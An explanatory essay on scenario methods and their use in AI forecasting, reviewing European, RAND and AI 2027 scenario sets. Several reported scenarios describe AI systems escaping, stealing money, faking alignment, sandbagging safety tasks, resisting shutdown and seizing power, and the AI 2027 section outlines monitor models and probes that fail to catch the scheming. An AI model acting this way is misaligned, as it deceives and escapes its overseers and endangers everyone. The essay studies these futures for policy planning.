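# Scenario methods for advanced AI and the decisions of its developers

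## What a scenario is and how one is built

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold from stated assumptions. People write scenarios to prepare for a decision or to test one they have partly made. For example, a general staff works through how a border incident might grow into a war, and an oil company works through what it would do if the exporting countries cut production. In the 2020s, researchers and governments applied the technique to artificial intelligence. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of computing papers for studies that use scenarios to explore a new technology and found 59. AI was the main subject of 21, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

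A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later score. If a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening before 2028, people can check by then whether it happened, and can judge the forecaster's accuracy over enough such claims. People can score a scenario this way only if its author gives it a probability or presents it as the most likely course, as some authors do. Otherwise, readers have to judge whether each step follows from the one before and whether the scenario describes anything worth preparing for.

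AI scenarios use a few common terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. These terms are imprecise, and forecast dates depend on how they are defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though a layperson might take the two for the same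 event.

### Kahn, Wack and the oil shock

The technique came out of Cold War planning. According to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, refined it after the Second World War. Kahn studied war between nuclear powers and had no past cases to draw on. Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events led to different outcomes, some desirable and some not. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical, more like a plot synopsis than a prediction, and gave them no probabilities.

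*The Use of Scenarios*, an early defence of the practice, came from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in the 1960s. It describes scenarios as artificial case histories that make up for a shortage of real ones, and as a way to find what planners now call branch points, the decisions or events after which a scenario splits into different futures. Critics had objected that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. The institute answered that nobody can be certain a scenario is far from a reality that is not yet known. That is fair, but it defends bad scenarios as well as good ones. The institute also wanted scenarios to be plausible, but warned that a good deal of real history would have looked implausible beforehand.

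Not everyone at RAND shared Kahn's dislike of numbers. *Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a review by Bradfield and colleagues that distinguishes a probabilistic school that began at RAND from an "intuitive logics" school that began at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell.

At Shell the central figure was Pierre Wack, whom Harvard Business Review (2013) describes as a former magazine editor with an interest in Eastern philosophy. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes the early work as a failure. Shell's planning system in the 1960s looked six years ahead and assumed the world would continue much as before. In a trial at the French subsidiary, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, whether France would open up its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful. The four resulting scenarios helped very little because they led only to obvious strategies that conflicted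 with one another.

The trial did teach the team to separate what was uncertain from what was predetermined. Wack uses "predetermined" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can tell that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days after that.

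So the planners went through the oil exporters one at a time. Iran's reserves would soon shrink relative to its output, which gave it a reason to sell less oil at a higher price. Saudi Arabia could earn far more than it could usefully spend. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. A supply squeeze was inevitable, and only its date, its size and people's reactions were uncertain. The 1972 scenarios put it in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack is recounting his own success here, but the episode does show that a scenario can get the mechanism right and the date wrong.

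### What can happen, and how to get there

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user needs answered: what will happen, what could happen, or how to reach a given target. Kahn and Wack both wanted to know what could happen. Each of the three kinds has two forms, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* names. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

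| Kind | Question | Two forms | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecast: the likely course. What-if: the course if a named event occurs | How AI spending develops if chip exports from Taiwan stop |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External: forces the user cannot control. Strategic: the user's own choices as well | What follows if a developer delays a release and its rivals do not |
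| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Preserving: by adjusting present arrangements. Transforming: by changing structures that stand in the way | What would have to happen for the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres |

Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn would not have called anything predictive a "scenario". They include predictive scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way. People who write about AI also use it that way.

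To write a normative scenario, an author chooses a future to reach or avoid and works backwards to find a sequence of events that leads to it. The UK government calls this backcasting. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* gives world government and total arms control as typical goals, and accepts that the author may have to distort the picture of the present or of the goal to connect them. This is a weakness, because the sequence may then include a step that no actual government would take. A recent variant, scenario scrutiny, tests a policy for this weakness by having an author try to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy works.

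### From a decision to a story

Suppose a government has to decide whether to pay now for inspectors who can check what a large data centre is computing. It may never need them, but if it does, it will probably not have the years it takes to train them.

Building a scenario starts with wording the question. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), warns that a team studying the future of the car will miss changes that a team studying mobility would catch. For the inspectors, "the future of AI" is too broad to manage, and "the future of chip audits" leaves out the treaties and companies that would make audits matter. The period has to be long enough for things to change, and the handbook suggests looking past the next election, ten or twenty years ahead.

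Next the team lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer, such as the supply of chips, the pace of research, relations between Washington and Beijing, and what the AI companies want. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with the governance of advanced AI, calls such forces strategic parameters, a term it takes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. They are the features of the world that determine which interventions are necessary, workable or useful. Its examples are the time until AI transforms society, the speed of progress around that point, and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Some forces on the list will turn out to be close to predetermined in Wack's sense, and the team includes these in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues, for example, think that trends in computing power have real predictive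 value because they follow from hardware economics.

The team then keeps the few forces that are both highly uncertain and highly consequential. The UK government did this for its *AI Scenarios 2030*, as reported in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). It identified critical uncertainties in capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, and drew an axis between two extremes for each. The end points alone give 32 possible combinations, but the government published only five scenarios. They range from a "slow burn" with little economic gain to a world in which leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceal goals of their own.

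A combination of values is only a row of labels, so somebody has to write the story that leads there from today, with people making decisions at particular moments. The label "agreement", for example, leaves out who proposed it, what the other side got in return, and what happened when the inspectors found something. The Hudson Institute counted it among the merits of scenarios that the writer has to work out such details, which an analyst working in the abstract can skip because no one set of them seems especially worth the trouble. The writer also has to make choices that no method settles. Barnett and colleagues quote the scholar Cynthia Selin as saying that scenarios are always "selective and political", even when their authors aim for balance.

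The signposts, which come last, are observable events that show which scenario the world is moving towards. Sarma and colleagues give two for planners who assume that AGI is far off: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either occurs, they argue, planners need to revise the assumptions behind the long timeline. A signpost is most useful when the team has agreed in advance how to respond to it.

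### Grids and tables

Combining values is the step that most needs a method. The most common method is the two-by-two grid. Scenario builders choose two uncertainties, draw them as crossing axes with the extremes of each at the ends, and write a story for each of the four corners. The UK government's *Scenarios*, a worksheet for workshop leaders, allots 45 to 60 minutes to choosing the axes. The groups then describe each world, name it, and work out what it means for them.

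*The current state of scenario development* (2007) attributes the grid to Wack and its popularity to a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz, and calls it unfortunate that most practitioners do not know the grid is one of more than two dozen techniques. Yet Wack himself complained of his French grid that crossing obvious uncertainties did not help anyone decide. Four worlds are few enough for a busy minister to remember, which probably explains much of the grid's success. The drawback is that everything else about the future has to be made to fit two axes.

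Examining values one at a time can also miss how they matter in combination. Convergence Analysis builds a three-by-three grid from two published sets of assumptions. The economist Anton Korinek distinguished business as usual, AGI in about twenty years and AGI in about five. The AI company Anthropic distinguished worlds in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. Considering each set separately, most people would prefer later AGI and easier safety. But where safety is easy, AGI might do more good than harm, so reaching it sooner could be better. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work under different courses of AI development, examined their five variables separately because four had three values and one had six, making 486 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at about four to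 six parameters.

Beyond that limit, planners can use a morphological table. Each uncertainty gets a column that lists its possible values, and one value from every column makes a candidate scenario. The number of candidates is the product of the column lengths, so it grows very fast as columns are added. Planners then check the values in pairs and discard every candidate that contains a pair that cannot occur together.

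A small table for the government with the inspectors might cover three uncertainties about 2035. The first is the capability of the best AI system, which could be below AGI, AGI or superintelligence. The second is whether people or AI systems do most AI research by then. The third is whether governments have let the developers race or have signed and kept an agreement that leaves AI research to people. Combining these gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 candidate scenarios.

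| Capability in 2035 | People do the research, race | People do the research, agreement | AI does the research, race | AI does the research, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below AGI | in | in | in | out: contradiction |
| AGI | in | in | in | out: contradiction |
| Superintelligence | out: judgement | out: judgement | in | out: contradiction |

The three cells in the last column are contradictory, because the agreement forbids what AI systems are supposed to be doing there. The other two exclusions are weaker. It is logically possible for human researchers to reach superintelligence by 2035, and an author who removes those cells is expressing a belief that they will not manage it without an intelligence explosion. Someone who disagrees should put the cells back. The seven remaining cells include one in which AI systems do most of the research and still fall short of AGI. This combination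 looks odd but is worth keeping, since it is the future in which the intelligence explosion fizzles, perhaps because experiments need more chips than anyone has.

In this table, superintelligence occurs only in a race, partly because the agreement is defined as barring AI systems from the research, and partly because the author judges that people will not reach it without them. Adding a third option for governments, an agreement that lets AI systems do research under inspection, raises the number of candidates to 18, of which 12 survive, including superintelligence without a race. That combination may matter most to a government that is thinking about inspectors.

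Larger tables need a computer. Convergence Analysis reports that Kilian and colleagues set out 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Ruling out pairs of values makes such a table manageable because there are fewer than 1,100 pairs. Kilian and colleagues took the links between values from a survey of experts, used a computer to find clusters, and wrote up the resulting four scenarios as narratives. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another, so that a policy can be represented as a change to one parameter with effects on the risk of catastrophe. This method requires the author to identify the influences correctly at the start.

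Consistency checks work on finished stories too. One of Shell's 1972 scenarios assumed that oil would stay abundant, and Wack's team listed three conditions for this. First, every oil province had to yield the necessary reserves, and Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If there were five provinces with independent chances, the probability that all would succeed would be about 1 in 400. Second, the exporting countries had to be willing to run down their reserves for money they could not spend. Third, supply had to escape interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to make up the loss. The planners named it the "three-miracles" scenario. It was useful because many managers had been assuming something like it without noticing.

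After ruling out contradictory scenarios, analysts must still choose which of the remaining ones to write up. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways this choice can go wrong. The scenarios may all be close to business as usual, or the set may mix mild and extreme ones arbitrarily. In either case, a strategy that does well across the set has not been tested well.

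### What is different about AI

Like Kahn, people forecasting AI lack past cases. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, but there is none for how often humanity survives the arrival of machines more capable than itself. Convergence Analysis collects some evidence that this makes AI hard to forecast. One analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress found that the crowd on the platform Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. Another analysis, of a different set of questions, found that the platform did better, but also that AI questions are unusually hard. In a later tournament on existential risks, experts and forecasters with strong records debated for months, but their views on AI did not converge.

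Convergence Analysis takes this as a reason to use scenarios alongside forecasts. People who write scenarios hold the same unreliable beliefs as people who make forecasts, but a scenario's author only has to be right that something could happen, which is easier than being right that it will. Some scenarios fail even this test, as the struck-out cells above show.

AI also differs from oil in that it may speed up its own development. If AI systems take over AI research, small differences in timing can become large differences in capability. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival leads by three months of progress at the ordinary pace, but if AI makes research ten times faster, the same lead amounts to thirty months of progress. The speed of progress and the automation of research therefore make a poor pair of axes for a scenario grid, since one largely drives the other. An important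 signpost is also out of public view. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI systems accelerate AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains. They add that the companies are best placed to measure it and have competitive reasons to keep the numbers to themselves.

The small number of developers also affects how scenarios for advanced AI are built. According to Global Government Forum, the UK government expects a few large companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. If there were thousands of developers, a scenario writer could treat their behaviour as an outside force. With only a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time), one board's decision to hold back a model can be a branch point. Wack's method of considering Iran and Saudi Arabia separately suits this situation rather well. Convergence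 Analysis observes that a parameter that is fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. The leading company decides how fast to train its next model, for example, but the government of Portugal has to treat that speed as an outside force.

### What counts as success

Convergence Analysis uses two further concepts to judge which outcomes are good, because a set of scenarios does not settle that. A threat model describes a path to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment or dystopia. A theory of victory describes a path by which humanity averts one. Common threat models include malicious use of AI, races between developers or states, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Not all of these end in existential catastrophe. A huge cyberattack would not by itself, but it could leave a society less able to cope with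 the next problem, or frighten governments into acting in time.

Planning towards a theory of victory may be easier than planning against threat models, because aiming at one outcome is simpler than avoiding many. Convergence Analysis wants such a theory to be plausible, to guide action and to be sustainable. To be sustainable, it has to keep reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a treaty held that risk at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without catastrophe would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Such a treaty could still be worth having if it gave people time to find something better.

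Theories of victory differ in how much they depend on people deciding well and how much they depend on the technology. Ordinary conduct might be enough if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, but if it is hard, somebody may have to give up a great deal of money or power on the basis of a warning. The word "optimistic" causes confusion because it can describe assumptions about either the technology or the decisions. Anthropic used it for worlds in which AI is easy to make safe. In a scenario that is optimistic about decisions, key actors decide well at points where their incentives pull the other way, and so overcome barriers the author has named. In a pragmatic scenario, firms and governments move in small steps and follow near-term incentives. A pragmatic scenario can still end well, since small steps may be enough if AI is easy to make safe.

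A scenario can be optimistic about decisions without being optimistic about the technology. Suppose that in 2029 a leading developer finds that its newest model hides its aims in every test the company has, and that no known training method stops it from doing so. The company publishes the result, although its rivals stand to gain. The American and Chinese governments repeat the tests, accept the results, and agree to stop training anything more capable for ten years, with inspectors in each other's data centres. This scenario is very optimistic about decisions, though it is as pessimistic about the technology as Anthropic's worst case.

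Shell had a similar scenario in 1972, in which the oil exporters were accommodating and the consuming countries had the foresight to cut their consumption at once. Wack called it a totally artificial construct and admitted that his team could not rationally justify it. Shell still had its operating companies test their strategies against it, as a check on plans they had made for harsher scenarios.

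## Sets of contrasting futures from the Centre for Future Generations and RAND

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and RAND each published a set of contrasting scenarios for advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios, each with two endings, written with Europe's position in mind. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) contains eight scenarios written with America's position in mind. Both sets are exploratory, and neither includes probabilities.

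### Nine yes-or-no questions

The European team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and began by reading other people's scenarios. They learned from Shell's energy scenarios, for example, how supply bottlenecks can hold back a technology. For AI, they studied "What 2026 looks like", a single detailed timeline that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

They then listed 25 parameters that could change a major decision about AI, and kept nine. They dropped those that act mainly through another parameter, such as a public backlash, which matters largely because it makes a safety agreement more likely. They also dropped those that mostly follow from others, such as job losses. The Centre for Future Generations defines each of the nine, and most of the definitions are precise enough to check. One of the nine parameters concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it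 learns in training, and anyone who can download them can run and alter the model.

| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents could make AI research as a whole at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
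| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent misuse that would kill over 1 million people, cost over $100 billion or shift election results by over 3 per cent |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI systems share their goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
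| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to restrict the most advanced models |

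Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team used the morphological method to rule out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

Some of the exclusions are doubtful. The team rules out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, except under a multilateral agreement, because it considers the two incompatible. That is correct if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, there would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American company would be less than a year ahead of China. None of the team's five scenarios has China in that position, but one of RAND's does.

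The European team also rules out an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. But governments can also race because of what they expect to happen. Pavel and colleagues say of their war scenario that beliefs about the value of AGI could cause a conflict whatever AGI can actually do. In the European team's own arms-race scenario, the American and Chinese projects begin in late 2026, about a year before AI agents greatly speed up the research.

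The team also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think such worlds unlikely. This is a reasonable choice for planners with limited time, but it means that how often open models lead to trouble in these stories is not evidence about open models.

About 20 experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. The first version of the arms-race scenario led only to war, and the team added a lasting standoff as a second ending in response to the experts' comments. The team also revised an ending of its fastest scenario to spread development among more developers and countries, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had released competitive open-weight models.

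### Five stories, ten endings

The five finished scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced development or several compete. Özcan and colleagues chart them on these two axes but admit that neither is precisely defined. The stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* start in mid-2025 and advance a few months at a time. The companies are invented, and the leading American one is called FrontierAI.

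| Scenario | Up to the split | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, AI agents stay unreliable and investors lose interest | A Bright Winter: cheap, modest AI spreads and people have time to adapt | Decentralised Mayhem: criminals use open models for mass hacking |
| Big AI | Useful agents make a few American companies dominant | The Agent Economy: a European rival and open models give customers a choice | Silicon Blackmail: American companies pull out of the EU, which has no substitute |
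| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes, steals about $140,000 and frightens governments into talks | Licensed Utopia: a treaty lets licensed companies build advanced AI under inspection | Unstable Pause: the US and China gradually abandon their restrictions |
| Arms Race | The US and China run secret national projects, and China steals American models | Multipolar World: an uneasy truce with outside monitors | Hot War: China invades Taiwan and automated forces escalate the fighting |
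| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and, by 2030, runs whole organisations | The Cognitive Revolution: great abundance, with people mostly following AI advice | Loss of Control: misaligned AI systems seize power |

The team attached rough numbers to the stories, and these are less reliable than the plots. They start with a largest training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and assume that in Take-off this grows 3.5-fold a year, slowing over time. Even without the slowdown, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2028, but in the story models have been trained with more than 10²⁹ by that summer. The team does say that comparing the scenarios matters more than any single figure.

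In several of the scenarios, nobody chooses between the two endings. In Plateau, FrontierAI gambles in early 2027 on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. The better ending follows if the run fails. If it succeeds, a rival called OmniAI matches the result four months later and publishes its model's weights, although its own tests have shown that the model can find obscure software flaws. OmniAI decides to publish, but it faces that decision only because FrontierAI's run succeeded.

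Take-off depends even more on luck. In late 2027 a few FrontierAI researchers suspect that the company's models are only pretending to share its aims, and executives dismiss their concerns. The scenario then splits into two endings, and the AI systems turn out to be friendly enough in only one of them. A company that wanted to avoid the worse ending would have to act on the researchers' warning, but neither ending shows what would happen if it did.

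In the Diplomacy scenario, the outcome depends on both decisions and technical luck. In February 2029 a safety-minded company, EthosAI, announces that it cannot make its newest model safe to release, and asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability level, including those that companies use only internally. Here the scenario is optimistic about decisions in the sense used here, because the company acts against its commercial interest. The two presidents respond more pragmatically, restricting public releases but letting internal development continue. In the better ending, researchers then find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems. In the worse one, developers adopt designs whose reasoning people cannot read, and the release ban keeps the best models away from outside researchers who might have helped.

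### Decisions that change the ending

Big AI and Arms Race are more useful to a government, because in both of them a decision does separate the endings.

In both endings of Big AI, the American government acts in early 2027 against open-weight models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In the better ending, it restricts the release of these models by American developers. The EU responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company, NimbusAI, trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One of the five American companies leaves the EU. In the worse ending, the president also claims authority abroad. His order bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models anywhere, and he threatens tighter controls on chip exports to enforce it. The EU responds with surprise audits and heavier penalties. Two American companies suspend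 their European operations, and the other three later begin to do so.

So the most important decision is whether Washington applies its rule to other countries. European competence also matters, because American restraint would achieve little if the cluster still had no building permit. Earlier in the same story, EU member states quarrel over where to put such clusters.

Arms Race splits after China proposes in July 2028 that it and the United States both pause military AI development. China links the offer to its conduct towards Taiwan, but the United States refuses because it could not verify China's compliance. A month later, in Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan. In Multipolar World, China blockades the island instead and threatens nuclear action, and the American president agrees to pause some military AI programmes. In return, China pauses its own, lifts some tariffs and guarantees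 supplies of critical minerals.

China chooses a blockade over an invasion, which gives the American president a chance to make concessions. He accepts much the same pause that his government turned down weeks earlier, still without a reliable way to verify it. The EU and several neutral countries offer only afterwards to station auditors at data centres and chip factories. An American official reading both endings might reasonably ask whether an imperfect deal in July would have been safer than a standoff in August, but neither ending includes a July deal.

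### RAND's grid

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so their set has no equivalent of Plateau. They also chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation.

One axis of their grid is how centralised AGI development is. The other is who gains power from it.

| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
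|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the first row, the democracies win by jointly denying their rivals chips and putting AGI to use quickly. In Cold War 2, attempts to deny rivals chips fail, and the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems. In The Wild Frontier, AGI turns out to be cheap, so criminals and small states have it too. In The Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty with inspections, but both powers evade it, so "halted" here means slowed.

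In the first scenario of the second row, AI is better at attack than defence. The American government takes direct control of development, and other countries fall more than a year behind. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI helps China watch its citizens and gives its leaders honest advice, which dictators usually struggle to get. In The AGI Coup, AI systems escape control and cooperate with one another. In the last scenario, China fears falling permanently behind and risks a war over Taiwan.

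Pavel and colleagues cite assumption-based planning as an inspiration for their method. In this RAND technique, planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, ask which could fail, and choose signposts to watch for signs of failure. Pavel and colleagues follow each short story with a discussion of its assumptions. They drafted scenarios from the literature and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. The drafts were rather different from the final scenarios, and included a "New Renaissance" in which AGI develops under strict controls and science flourishes. Interviewees generally disliked treating the outcome as a win or a loss for the United States, which is one reason the grid has four outcomes.

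The grid is odd because one axis is a cause and the other, unlike in Wack's French grid, is the consequences. All four consequences appear in both rows, so knowing the row doesn't help a reader predict the column. The grid therefore cannot show what Pavel and colleagues conclude, that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor. The columns differ because of a longer list of assumptions about how much AGI costs, whether it favours attack, and whether anyone can control it. A policymaker would probably learn more from that list than from the grid.

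The two sets also judge outcomes from the viewpoints of different regions. The New '90s counts as a success for the United States, which decides who may use the most advanced AGI, but a European government might find it quite similar to Silicon Blackmail.

### Using a set, and checking it against events

The government from the previous section, which was considering whether to train data-centre inspectors, can test the idea against the five European scenarios. In Plateau, Big AI and Take-off, no country signs an agreement that would require inspectors. In Diplomacy, the two presidents agree only to limit public releases, partly because nobody is ready to check anything stricter. In Arms Race, the lack of verification is the stated reason for refusing a pause. Training inspectors would therefore waste money in three scenarios but might be decisive in the other two, which a government that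 prepared for only one future could easily miss.

The same exercise exposes weaknesses in a popular policy, the use of open-weight models for public services. A European government that relies on them does well in A Bright Winter and The Agent Economy. But in Decentralised Mayhem, criminals use the same kind of model to attack its towns, and in Silicon Blackmail, the American order cuts off the supply of large new open-weight models.

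But the government cannot decide whether to pay for the inspectors without judging how likely the scenarios are. If training them costs 1 and would save 10 in either Diplomacy or Arms Race, it is worth doing when those two scenarios together have more than a 10 per cent chance. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities and decided against it, and two scenarios out of five do not necessarily have a 40 per cent chance between them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, which is sensible as far as the budget allows. Timing matters too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's crisis games, participants' advice to the American government depended on how long they thought it had to act.

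Agreement between the two sets also adds little evidence. Both teams treat centralisation as a main variable, but they drew on some of the same people. Kokotajlo commented on the European drafts, and Pavel and colleagues cite his later work. Jeff Alstott of RAND also commented on those drafts, and Pavel and colleagues thank him for his support.

Events so far count against the Plateau scenario, in which AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and officials no longer expect AI to give either superpower a decisive military edge. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the American security think tank CNAS, describes AI as still progressing at a steady pace, so the technical ceiling has not appeared on schedule. The paper's subject, how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China, shows that the rivalry is still a concern. Continued progress also weakens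 the assumption that investors would leave, since they were expected to do so partly out of disappointment with the technology. The assumption of slow adoption could still prove right, because a company may take years to reorganise its work around a model that keeps improving.

Steady progress fits the other four scenarios about equally well, so it gives little reason to favour any one of them. The dates in Take-off look early even by the later judgement of two of its authors. In that scenario, FrontierAI claims to have reached AGI before the end of 2027. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which Özcan also co-wrote, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. A plateau could still come in 2028 or later, but AI would by then be more capable than in the plateau story, and a planner would have to rewrite both of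 that story's endings to prepare for it.

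## AI 2027, one detailed forecast with two endings

The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, three months before the Centre for Future Generations and RAND published their thirteen scenarios. It put most of its effort into a single scenario, a largely month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. The scenario is predictive because the team wrote it as its best guess, although it splits into two endings near the end of 2027.

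Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 timeline the European team had studied, leads the project. He previously worked on governance at OpenAI. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who has one of the best records in forecasting competitions, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

### Writing it twice

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said that when they got to the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop and run war games, in which people play the companies and governments, to get ideas for what might happen next. The team drew on about 25 of these exercises, and more than 100 people commented on a draft from December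 2024. Kokotajlo estimated that the work took five people more than half a year full-time.

The games produced some ideas that the team had not considered. In one game, the players had their AI systems invent a reliable lie detector for people. The American and Chinese leaders could then use it to check whether the other side was keeping a treaty, but the American president also used it to test his subordinates' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. In the published scenario, lie detection is one of four ways to verify an agreement, and politicians dislike it because it would limit their ability to lie.

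The team first wrote the race ending, in which AI systems take over, by asking what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* says this was harder because the story had to get from a rather difficult situation to a good result. For this ending, the team instead asked what would most likely leave people in control, so it is partly a normative scenario, even though the team doesn't recommend it. Their recommendations came later, in AI 2040's Plan A.

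### From coding assistant to suspect

The story centers on OpenBrain, an invented American developer that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Its American rivals and the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, start three to nine months behind.

The team uses a multiplier to measure how much AI help speeds up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier excludes progress from adding computing power, which the team thinks accounts for about half of the total. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

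| Date | Model | Multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems under careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than the best human engineer, and much faster |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research, with people giving high-level feedback |
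| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Does AI research better than any person |

AI 2027 assumes that adding labour speeds up research less than proportionally. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research and experiments need scarce computing power.

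Meanwhile, China brings its AI researchers together under DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, which keeps DeepCent within a few months of OpenBrain.

OpenBrain also loses the ability to read its models' reasoning. Until March 2027, the models work through problems in written text, which researchers can check. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which carry perhaps a thousand times more information but are hard for people to interpret. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first models to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will turn out better.

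Training makes things worse because it mainly rewards success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain's trainers can check whether a model is honest about, say, a coding result, but on many other questions they can only reward it for seeming honest. By September, Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, regardless of what people want. Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to it.

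### Ten votes

In AI 2027, there is good reason to suspect Agent-4 but no proof, and nobody catches it doing anything dramatic. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when its workings are disturbed with random noise, as if it had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. Tests on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming.

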